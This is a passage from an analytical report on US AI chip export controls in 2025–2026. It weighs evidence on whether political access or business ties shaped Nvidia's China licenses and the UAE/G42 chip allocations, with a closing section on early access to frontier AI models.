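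The replacement took 18 months. BIS sent a draft to the White House budget office in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In the meantime, BIS decided on large foreign sales, including those to the Gulf, case by case. Companies were also unsure which older requirements still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved a 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad to a different part of the regulations, and exporters asked whether the requirement still applied, according to Holland & Knight (2026). On May 31, 2026, more than a year after the press release, BIS confirmed that it did. This kind of uncertainty favors companies that can get answers directly from officials.

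In November 2026 BIS finally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains what replaced it:

- AI chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license, with an exception for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States.
- Exporters anywhere need a license to supply a data center that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute, equal to about 760 H100s.

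The new system combines published thresholds with individual decisions above them. The licensing agency may also have little control over its own policy. In its press release, BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had ordered the rule and written it. This is lawful in principle, because the 2018 Act gives the power over exports to the president, who exercises it mainly through Commerce. But the safeguards in the licensing procedure, such as the career official who chairs the Operating Committee, apply only to decisions within a policy that others may have written.

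### The Loral precedent

A Democratic administration faced similar accusations in the 1990s over the satellite maker Loral. After the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, Congress barred American companies from launching satellites on Chinese rockets unless the president waived the ban in the national interest. Both George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton granted waivers. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, was one of the Democratic Party's largest donors and gave it more than $600,000 in the 1996 election cycle.

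In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a Loral-built satellite crashed just after liftoff. Loral led a review of the accident, and its findings reached Chinese engineers without the license that the State Department said Loral needed. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation. Also in 1996, President Clinton moved most licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which exporters generally found easier to deal with.

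Clinton approved another Loral launch in February 1998, while the investigation was still open. The Justice Department had warned that a waiver could harm any prosecution, because a jury might wonder why the president had let the company do more of the same business. A Loral executive had written to Clinton's national security adviser days before the approval that the company could lose the contract if the decision took much longer. The White House told critics that the waiver had the support of the State and Defense Departments and continued Bush's policy. Schwartz denied asking for favors.

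Investigators found stronger evidence of a technology leak than of favoritism. In 1999 a House committee chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox reported that Loral and another satellite maker, Hughes, had passed on know-how that could make Chinese rockets more reliable. Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $14 million and spend another $6 million on compliance, without admitting wrongdoing, and the Justice Department filed no criminal charges. Charles La Bella, who had led the department's campaign-finance task force, found no evidence that Schwartz's donations had corruptly influenced the president. The donations, the letter and the overruled warning looked suspicious together, but each had an ordinary explanation, and the earlier waivers under Bush made those explanations more plausible.

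In October 1998, before the investigations had ended, Congress voted to return satellite licensing to the State Department, effective the following March. American manufacturers soon complained that the stricter system was costing them sales, and a European competitor marketed satellites that needed no US license. A law that took effect in 2013 allowed most commercial satellites to move back to the Commerce Department's control but kept the ban on exports to China.

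Moving the licenses to the State Department addressed the leak of rocket technology, but it would have done little about favoritism. The 1998 waiver was the president's own decision, and he could have signed it whichever department issued the licenses.

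## Did political access shape the licenses for AI chips to China?

Nvidia's sales to China have raised the same suspicion as Loral's satellite launches, because a company with unusually good access to the president got approvals worth billions of dollars. The case mainly concerns two chips, the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within earlier export limits, and the H200, which is several times more powerful.

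### Meetings and decisions in 2025

On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 in China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use. In July the administration said it would grant licenses, and in August BIS began issuing them under the 15% revenue deal. On December 8 President Trump announced that he would also allow H200 sales.

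Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, had been in contact with Trump shortly before each decision.

| Contact | Decision that followed | Good for Nvidia? |
|---|---|---|
| Early April: Huang attends a dinner at Trump's Florida club that cost $1 million a head, according to NPR | April 9: the government requires a license for the H20 | No |
| July 10: Huang meets Trump at the White House | July 14: Nvidia announces that the government has promised H20 licenses | Yes |
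| August 6: Huang meets Trump again | August 8: BIS reportedly starts issuing the licenses | Yes |
| December 3: Huang meets Trump and Republican senators | December 8: Trump announces H200 sales | Yes |

The April dinner is a reason to be careful about inferring influence from such sequences. NPR reported that after the dinner, the White House dropped its plan to restrict the H20. Nvidia later disclosed that the government had imposed the license requirement on the same day NPR published its report, so any favor Huang got at the dinner lasted less than a week.

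The table also leaves out the contacts that led to nothing. Huang joined Trump in Saudi Arabia in May and at a state banquet in Britain in September, but no decision on chips for China followed soon after either trip. In November Trump said he would keep Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell series, for American customers, and the December approval excluded those chips. Someone who meets the president this often will usually have met him shortly before any decision. The meetings still show that Huang could make his case in person, which few other exporters could.

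### Donations, lobbying and the GAIN AI Act

Nvidia gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, and Huang has said publicly that the company contributed to the new White House ballroom. It reported $640,000 of federal lobbying for 2024 and several times as much for 2025. These sums are small compared with the $4.5 billion the company had just lost to one licensing decision. If the donations bought the licenses, the price was implausibly low, as it would have been for the tariff exemptions.

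Congress also dropped a measure that Nvidia opposed, the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate had passed in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Nvidia said its sales abroad did not deprive American customers of chips, and on December 3 Huang told reporters that the measure would harm the United States even more than the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule. Negotiators published the final defense bill without the measure on December 7, and Trump announced the H200 sales the next day.

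Political money does not explain this result well, because both sides included large donors. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, reportedly supported the act, and the White House had listed both among the ballroom's donors. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, sided with Nvidia and opposed the act. But he had also argued publicly for selling weaker chips to China, so his opposition may have reflected his own views.

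The act's supporters got a weaker version of what they wanted in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which made exporters certify that their sales would not delay any American order. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then voted 42–2 for another bill to restrict chip exports, despite opposition from within the White House, as Roll Call (2026) reported. The bill, sponsored by the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, would require the administration to notify lawmakers before some exports, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Any influence Nvidia had with the White House did not extend to most Republicans on that committee.

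### Trade talks, technology and revenue

The trade talks with China are the best competing explanation for the timing of these decisions. The April restriction came while the two countries were rapidly raising tariffs on each other and China was limiting exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had made H20 sales part of a deal over those magnets. The H200 announcement came less than six weeks after Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed on a trade truce. If this explanation is right, Huang's meetings coincided with decisions that the negotiations would have produced anyway.

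In August 2025, soon after BIS began issuing licenses, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. They may have wanted a stronger chip, or only the precedent set by the licenses, but their response makes it less convincing that the United States licensed the chips as a trade concession to China.

Officials also argued that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from Huawei. The administration said the chips were generations behind the latest technology, Axios reported. Huang made much the same argument in public. If he persuaded Trump, his lobbying succeeded, but it was also favoritism only if officials would have rejected the same argument from a company they disliked.

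The lost revenue gave Nvidia a reason to push for the sales, and the government had a reason to agree because it would receive a share of the revenue from them. Nvidia also says that foreign sales help pay for research that keeps the United States ahead.

AMD's treatment is evidence against personal favoritism toward Huang. AMD got the same 15% terms in August, and the January rule covered its competing chip, although its chief executive appeared much less often in reports of White House meetings. However, Nvidia's access could still have shaped a policy that also benefited AMD.

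### The released license records

On November 19, 2026, the Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS records of applications to sell AI chips to China that embarrassed the Republican administration. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), called this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the 2018 export control law. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren had earlier used their powers under that law to demand license files, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks.

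The records cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from December 2025 through May 2026. Companies asked to sell 3,444,160 chips, and BIS approved 879,868, or 26%, across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The committee highlighted four buyers that the Defense Department now lists as Chinese military companies. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives their totals, and Jeong Seung-pil (2026) of the South Korean news site iNews24 gives the dates they joined the list.

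| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approvals | Added to the military list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% | June 2026 |
| All others | 607,868 | 69.1% | – |

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology controls in the Biden White House, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips had gone to military-linked companies, and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review. The share is 31% under the Defense Department's current list, but it was 17% when BIS made its decisions, because only Tencent was listed then. Jeong pointed out that being on that list does not automatically bar a company from getting a license, because the Commerce Department keeps a separate list for that purpose. Approving 150,000 chips for a company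 the Defense Department had already listed still calls for an explanation, particularly since that department reviews license applications.

BIS also often licensed sales to Chinese companies that Washington officially distrusted before Huang's meetings with Trump. Between November 2020 and April 2021, at the end of Trump's first term and the start of Biden's, suppliers received 113 licenses worth $61 billion for sales to Huawei and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for sales to the chipmaker SMIC, according to VnExpress. Most of those goods were probably far less sensitive than an H200.

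### What a 26% approval rate can mean

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took BIS's approval of about one chip in four as a sign that the agency was screening the sales. "There was a process in place," he told CNBC. But Meeks thought the agency had approved the sales "with little scrutiny".

The total number of chips approved cannot settle this disagreement. Suppose eight Chinese companies each request 100,000 chips. One agency investigates them, rejects six and approves the other two in full. Another agency investigates none of them and gives each a quarter of its request. Both approve 25% of the chips, but only the first has screened the buyers. The January rule capped China's purchases relative to US sales, so BIS had a reason to cut quantities regardless of who the buyers were.

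The number of chips requested is also a poor baseline. On December 19, 2025, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent, which was 13% of all the chips requested in the six months. BIS approved 150,000 for Tencent in total, about a third of that one request. A seller that expects a cut has reason to ask for more than it needs, which would make BIS look stricter than it was. But VnExpress reported that BIS has pointed out that exporters usually apply when they think they will succeed. This can make an agency look more lenient than it is.

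Comparisons with earlier years don't help much. The government approved 69.9% of applications involving China in fiscal 2022, according to congressional testimony reported by Shepardson of Reuters. That figure covers every kind of product and counts each application equally, whether it is for one machine or 100,000 chips.

The records cover only two exporters and 21 approvals, too few for a statistical test of favoritism. The refusals would be more informative, especially if other departments had objected to similar buyers and BIS had overruled only some of those objections. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals, and that several agencies take part in the decisions.

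Nvidia's spokesperson, John Rizzo, said the review had taken "more than half a year" and had led to strict conditions and limited volumes. That seems to conflict with the reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Both could be true if the process began slowly or Kessler was trying to clear a delay. The dates on individual applications would show whether Nvidia's moved faster than others. For comparison, the average China application took about 77 days in fiscal 2022. AMD said it complies with export law, and the Commerce Department said it had followed its January rule, which added security requirements.

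### Low risk ratings and suspected front companies

According to the committee, the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every application from Nvidia and AMD, apparently by the companies themselves. Jeong attributes the low rating of the suspected front companies to Nvidia, which had an obvious interest in giving it. Officials cannot use a rating that never varies to identify risky buyers, so it matters how BIS checked it.

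Two companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, look particularly doubtful. According to CNBC, The New York Times found that both had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Neither company replied to CNBC. Mast called them "fake companies" and suspected smuggling fronts. His committee also raised questions about a third company, Aivres Systems.

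It is less clear what BIS allowed the two companies to do. The Tom's Hardware headline *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes them as approved buyers, but Jeong reported that the applications named them as possible installers of data center equipment. Mast said only that it would be a tremendous concern "if" BIS had approved sales to them. An installer may still have enough physical access to divert chips, so there is a security problem either way. But that problem could come from careless screening rather than from a wish in Washington to help Nvidia.

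The BIS summary, dated May 11, marked the licenses "approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received 10,000 each, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Patrick Moorhead of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy told CNBC that Beijing's refusal to authorize imports had limited sales.

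Sales seem to have increased after that. In November Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of quarterly revenue from the H200 and related chips in China. If all of it had come from H200s at $30,000 each, Nvidia would have sold about 80,000 of them, or 9% of the 879,868 chips BIS had approved for both companies. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The licenses were valuable to Nvidia, but much less than the number of approved chips would suggest.

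### The Megaspeed investigation

An agency can also help a company by going easy on it or its customers when they may have broken the rules. This favoritism is harder to see than a favorable license, because a case nobody pursues may leave no public decision.

In 2025 Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose billions of dollars in imports C4ADS had examined, on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Their work suddenly stopped late that year, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had emailed the agents to ask about the inquiry, saying that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them.

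Agents often talk to companies about a case, but these agents were alarmed that Nvidia had invoked their own superior, a Trump appointee. Some officials thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia broke government procedure and could taint the investigation. The department then transferred the case to the Justice Department. People familiar with the matter said the transfer was meant to protect the case and that the Justice Department is conducting a criminal inquiry.

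On this account, the email stopped the Commerce Department's work, but the government did not bury the case. It moved it away from the official whose role looked improper, though the transfer may have caused a delay. The Times could not establish why Teter wrote to the agents, and how serious the episode was depends largely on what he and Kessler had discussed. Kessler may only have told a supplier with useful sales records whom to call. It would be much worse if he had offered the company a way to learn about, or influence, a confidential inquiry into one of its customers.

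According to the Times, Huang also had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, whom US officials now believe to be a Chinese spy. This conflict of interest gave him a personal reason, besides sales, to trust a customer that Nvidia should have been screening. It does not show that any US official had a reason to protect Megaspeed.

### Stalled cases and the Senate hearings

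Other accounts suggest the problem went beyond Megaspeed. In November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported that former officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. In December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that, according to one source, cases had "died inside Commerce", and that investigators turned to the FBI instead.

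These allegations are serious, but they could reflect either mismanagement or selective enforcement. A badly run department would let many kinds of cases stall, and the former officials' complaints about chaos partly support that explanation. If enforcement was selective, smuggling cases involving Nvidia's chips would have stalled while equally strong cases involving other companies' products went ahead. A list of BIS investigations showing when each one opened, who closed it and why would help distinguish the two explanations.

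The government's next major move went against Nvidia's commercial interests. On November 16 BIS announced its limits on remote access. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires companies selling advanced chips to carry out "robust due diligence" on who owns and controls their customers. The rule came a week after the Times report, so it may show that publicity can overcome a company's influence, but it is weak evidence about how officials treated Nvidia before the scandal.

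Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, appearing as Nvidia's chief executive although CNBC had reported in November that he had resigned. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or planning to. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so, and he promised to cooperate with any government inquiry. He also said he had never given Alice Huang confidential information or thought she was a spy, and that the government had never given him a defensive intelligence briefing about her.

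Huang denied knowing of any diversion but did not deny that it had occurred. He acknowledged that recent reports had raised further questions about Megaspeed, and said Nvidia had created a chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. His written statement does not mention Teter's email or Kessler, so it does not address the question of political access.

Senators from both parties were hostile. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors, and alleged that his "friends in the Trump administration" stood to make a lot of money from the sales. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate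 testimony* (2026) reported that some lawmakers accused him of lying about Nvidia's sales in China. If officials did profit personally, their financial records could show it, and the case would become one of corruption rather than access.

Lutnick has agreed to testify and is due to appear on December 17. He can say what he knew about Kessler's contact with Nvidia and whether other companies in similar circumstances could approach investigators the same way.

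### How strong is the evidence?

The timing of the meetings, donations and approvals in 2025 is the weakest kind of evidence, and the trade talks explain many of the same dates. Two other pieces of evidence make the case somewhat stronger than timing alone. The Megaspeed email is documentary evidence, and officials who knew the case considered the contact behind it irregular. The reports that Kessler hurried H200 approvals over other agencies' objections also suggest a departure from normal procedure.

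The evidence does not clearly establish favoritism. Meeks has complained that Commerce delayed other license reviews for long periods while approving chips for China. That could be unequal treatment, but to show it he would need to identify exporters with comparable applications. AMD, the closest available comparison, got the same terms as Nvidia. There are too few decisions for a statistical test, and no published document or named witness describes an approval given in return for money or support.

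The available evidence therefore supports the claim that Nvidia had exceptional access and that officials may have bent procedures for it, but it does not establish patronage. Favoritism would be much more likely if the unpublished files showed that officials dismissed a security objection for Nvidia after accepting the same objection against another exporter. It would be less likely if the files included a memo from before Huang's July meeting that tied the H20 licenses to Chinese magnets.

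## Did private business deals shape the allocation of chips to the Gulf?

Gulf money went to the president's own family, and the sums were much larger than in the case of Nvidia's China licenses, where critics can point to meetings and fairly small donations. Four days before Donald Trump took office, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business. Tahnoon also chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that later got American chips despite years of official doubts about its ties to China.

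### From framework to license-free access

Trump announced an AI agreement with the UAE on a visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. According to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, the agreement reportedly let the country import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and most of the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to match the investment with spending on data centers in the United States. The White House said the UAE also committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion", The Cipher Brief reported. G42's yearly share alone was about twice what the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would by default have allowed the whole country through 2027.

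Exports under the framework still needed licenses, though critics often describe the framework itself as one. Two months later BIS had approved no chips for the UAE or Saudi Arabia, Middle East Eye reported, and US officials were debating whether to allow direct sales to G42. BIS reportedly approved some Nvidia sales to the UAE in October. In November the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third of G42's yearly share. On the same day it gave an equal allowance to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The UAE's ambassador said the first chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026.

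In July 2026 BIS replaced many individual UAE licenses with a list of approved buyers. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows UAE government agencies and ten companies to receive AI chips without a license. Eight are American: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The other two are G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, which must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply to keep their status. BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX, another of Tahnoon's investment companies.

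BIS did not explain how it chose the first ten companies. Other companies can ask to join, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which review ordinary license applications, have no stated role.

### The World Liberty and MGX deals

World Liberty has confirmed the sale of the 49% stake. Weiss (2026), in *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto*, reported that the two men who signed for the buyer also held top positions at G42. The price valued World Liberty at about $1 billion. Its only product at the time was a token it had sold to investors for $550 million.

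The buyer paid half, $250 million, up front. About $187 million of that went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities affiliated with Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy, according to a letter from House Oversight Democrats (2026). G42's chief executive and general counsel took two of the five seats on World Liberty's board, alongside Eric Trump and Witkoff's son Zach.

Senator Elizabeth Warren later put the president's own gain from the deal at $263 million, citing his financial disclosure. This fits the earlier figures if the buyer has paid in full. The family entities received about 75% of the first payment, and Trump personally owns 70% of one of them. If the same shares applied to the whole price, he would get

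0.70 × 0.75 × $500 million = $262.5 million.

The second deal involved USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. MGX used it to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer of a stablecoin holds customers' dollars in reserve, usually in government debt, and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion earns $80 million a year for as long as the coins stay in circulation. MGX could have paid in ordinary dollars, so using USD1 gave World Liberty a large benefit at little apparent cost to MGX.

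### The two timelines

| Date | Chips | Business deals |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Diffusion Rule caps imports to the UAE | Tahnoon's company signs for 49% of World Liberty |
| March 2025 | Tahnoon visits the White House to discuss investment | World Liberty launches USD1; Binance announces MGX's investment |
| May 2025 | Commerce drops the Diffusion Rule; Trump announces the UAE framework | World Liberty says that MGX will pay with USD1 |
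| July 2025 | Officials hold up direct sales to G42 | – |
| November 2025 | Commerce approves up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain | – |
| January 2026 | – | The Wall Street Journal reveals the 49% stake |
| May 2026 | The first chips under the framework reach the UAE | – |
| July 2026 | BIS exempts G42 from licensing and promises MGX favorable review | Warren cites Trump's disclosure of his gain |

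The timing is weak evidence that money was exchanged for chips, because almost any sequence in which the money came first would also fit an exchange. The six-month wait for G42's license fits one less well, although the framework already included the main concession, which was to let G42 buy chips directly.

The size of the payment is more informative, because $500 million does not look implausibly small for what it would have bought, as the sums did with the tariff exemptions and Nvidia's donations. The G42 approval was worth over $1 billion, or about $30,000 a chip, according to a June letter from five Democratic senators (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). At that price, G42's yearly allocation would cost about $3 billion, so $500 million would not be an absurd amount to pay for access to it. But Tahnoon's company also got nearly half of a business, so only any amount it paid above the stake's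 real value could have been a payment for something else.

The stake was secret for a year, so Congress and the public could not question the framework on that basis when Trump announced it. Many of the officials who worked on the licenses may not have known about the stake either, in which case they could not have been trying to reward it. An investigator would therefore want to know who knew about the stake and whether those people took part in the chip decisions.

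### Denials and the strategic case

World Liberty's spokesperson, David Wachsman, called any link between the deal and the chip policy "100% false", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm*. He said that Trump and Witkoff had no role in the deal and had not been involved in the company since taking office. The White House counsel, David Warrington, said the president is not involved in business deals "that would implicate his constitutional responsibilities" and that Witkoff follows the ethics rules. A person close to Witkoff said Witkoff had been briefed on the G42 negotiations as Middle East envoy but had not taken part.

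The White House also says there is no conflict of interest, because Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage. That answers the charge that he runs the company, but a conflict arises when an official can gain privately from a public decision, and Trump still benefits from the trust's income. The main federal criminal law on conflicts of interest covers most of his appointees but exempts the president, so he can have a conflict without committing a crime.

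The public case for selling chips to the UAE was also substantial. The country has cheap energy and enormous funds to invest, and supporters of the framework wanted Gulf data centers to run on American technology instead of Huawei's. The Biden administration had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, before the World Liberty deal. When BIS upgraded the country in July 2026, it also credited Emirati support in the war against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* described the chips as a reward for that help.

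The war is the best alternative explanation for the July rule, but it began in February 2026, so it cannot explain the framework or the November licenses. The administration justified those on the grounds of investment and technological influence. G42 (2025) said of its November approval that it would "continue to match in the U.S." what it built in the UAE. But House Democrats were still asking in August 2026 for the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion, so outsiders cannot easily check what the UAE owes in return. Unpublished conditions may also let officials steer the investment toward American companies they like.

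Tahnoon's several roles also help explain why the chip buyers and the crypto investors overlap. He oversees a sovereign wealth fund, G42 and MGX, as well as the UAE's national security. Almost any large AI agreement with the country would have benefited one of his companies, whether or not he had invested in World Liberty.

The policy may have been unwise even if it was well meant. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reported that Iranian missiles again hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain after a ceasefire collapsed, and argued that the attacks confirmed the risk of putting important AI infrastructure in the region.

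### Dissent inside the government

One security objection to G42 was that technology it supplied had reached Huawei and helped extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. US intelligence agencies learned this in 2022, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Middle East Eye. G42 says a compliance system it developed under BIS guidelines will govern its use of the American chips. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected "inaccurate" commentary on the July rule and argued that the rule would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

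Five people, three of them former officials, told Politico that career staff at the Commerce Department warned against the upgrade and that the administration ignored them (*Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*). The warnings make it hard to present the decision as a routine use of existing standards, although a president may overrule staff for good reasons, and the Iran war gave him one.

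Political appointees had also taken more control over ordinary licenses. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler insisted on being able to veto nearly every application, though his predecessors had rarely got involved in individual cases, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final say. This control would have made it easier to favor G42, but it also affected applicants with no known ties to the Trumps.

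### Saudi Arabia, India and the Microsoft precedent

Humain's license gave it the same allowance as G42 on the same day in November 2025, which is good evidence that G42 got no special favor then. But the Saudi government also had business ties to Trump's family. The fund that owns Humain had put $2 billion into an investment firm run by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, and a Saudi developer pays to use the Trump name. The equal allowances therefore can't show how the administration would have treated a government without such ties.

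The two countries' treatment diverged in July 2026, when BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a set of close export-control partners that includes Britain and Australia. The UAE was the first Arab country to get that status (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). In a letter to Lutnick, Warren objected that the UAE is the only member of the group that belongs to none of the four international export-control agreements (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs also wrote that the designation "sits oddly" for this reason (*US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*).

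India is a partial precedent. The first Trump administration put India in the same group in 2018, when it belonged to three of the four agreements, citing its status as a Major Defense Partner. The UAE has that status too, so the July upgrade had a recognizable basis, even if it loosened the usual standard.

Special terms for named companies, like those in the UAE, are harder to find in other countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the November 2026 license requirements for five more countries, which exempt qualifying American companies. The UAE's list also exempts two local companies, at least until April 2027, and MGX has a separate promise of favorable review.

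The US was already licensing AI chips for the UAE under Biden. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. The Biden administration then licensed Microsoft to bring the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the UAE. Some Republican lawmakers worried that the partnership would expose American technology to China. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed Microsoft to bring in the equivalent of another 60,400.

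This history shows that a government with no known financial tie to Tahnoon also saw value in working with G42. The larger part of the 2025 framework, the chips for American companies, is therefore fairly easy to explain without World Liberty. The fifth that went to G42 is harder to explain that way. Under the Microsoft arrangement, an American company held the license and controlled the chips. Letting G42 buy its own chips removed that safeguard, and evidence of improper influence would matter most for that decision.

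### Inspectors general and Congress

Democratic senators Warren and Elissa Slotkin first asked for an investigation of Witkoff and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, in September 2025, before the 49% stake was public. They wrote to the inspectors general of the State and Commerce Departments and to the Office of Government Ethics, The Hill reported. In December, the State Department's inspector general confirmed that the office was evaluating the request, according to *Sacks, Witkoff could face ethics probe over UAE deals* (Chalfant, 2025). The reply did not commit the office to any action, and Middle East Eye said it looked like a standard response.

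After the Wall Street Journal revealed the stake, House Democrats sent the Commerce Department's acting inspector general a more detailed request in February 2026, asking who had initiated the licenses, whether the decision came from the White House, which agencies objected, and whether career staff had made the final decisions. The inspector general does not appear to have announced an investigation. Also in February, Representative Ro Khanna alerted the US attorney in Delaware, where one of the companies behind the purchase was registered. His letter, from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), raised the constitutional ban on officials accepting payments from foreign states without Congress's consent.

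Kessler gave the one sworn answer Congress has obtained, testifying in July 2026 that he had never discussed UAE export restrictions with World Liberty's representatives or the president's family. He did not say whether Lutnick had. Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks then asked Lutnick in a letter whether he had, and requested the other departments' recommendations by September 2 (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026). Lutnick could answer when he testifies on December 17.

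Democrats had little power to compel answers while Republicans controlled both chambers, but that changes in January 2027. On November 18, House Oversight Democrats (2026) told Eric Trump to preserve his records. Warren, who is due to chair the Senate Banking Committee, said that if witnesses would not come voluntarily, "that's what subpoenas were invented for" (quoted in Raw Story's *'What in the world?' Trump sons face big trouble*, 2026). Kamlager-Dove had said in February that she planned to investigate the chip deal once her party had the majority.

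The most useful documents would show when officials first agreed to sell chips to G42 directly, and who pressed for it. A proposal for direct sales from before January 2025, or a staff recommendation to treat G42 and Humain alike, would weaken the evidence of favoritism. The evidence would be much stronger if someone who knew about the World Liberty stake had got G42's share approved despite written objections.

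Later decisions may leave less evidence. BIS expects the UAE's new status to reduce the number of license applications by about 50 a year. A shipment that needs no license leaves mainly a customs filing and the exporter's own records, with no recommendations from other departments for Congress to request.

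## Who decides which customers may use the strongest AI models?

American developers chose which customers got early access to their AI models until June 2026, when the government began to take part. Such access may leave no public record, because a developer can grant it by changing the settings on a customer's account, whereas a shipment of chips leaves at least a customs filing.

### Access chosen by the labs

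In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not plan to make it generally available. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software.

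There is a good security reason to give defenders access first. Attackers can use a flaw until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Even a fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed Windows flaw. These claims come from the company that sells the model, but it has published technical details of some of the flaws, which outsiders can check.

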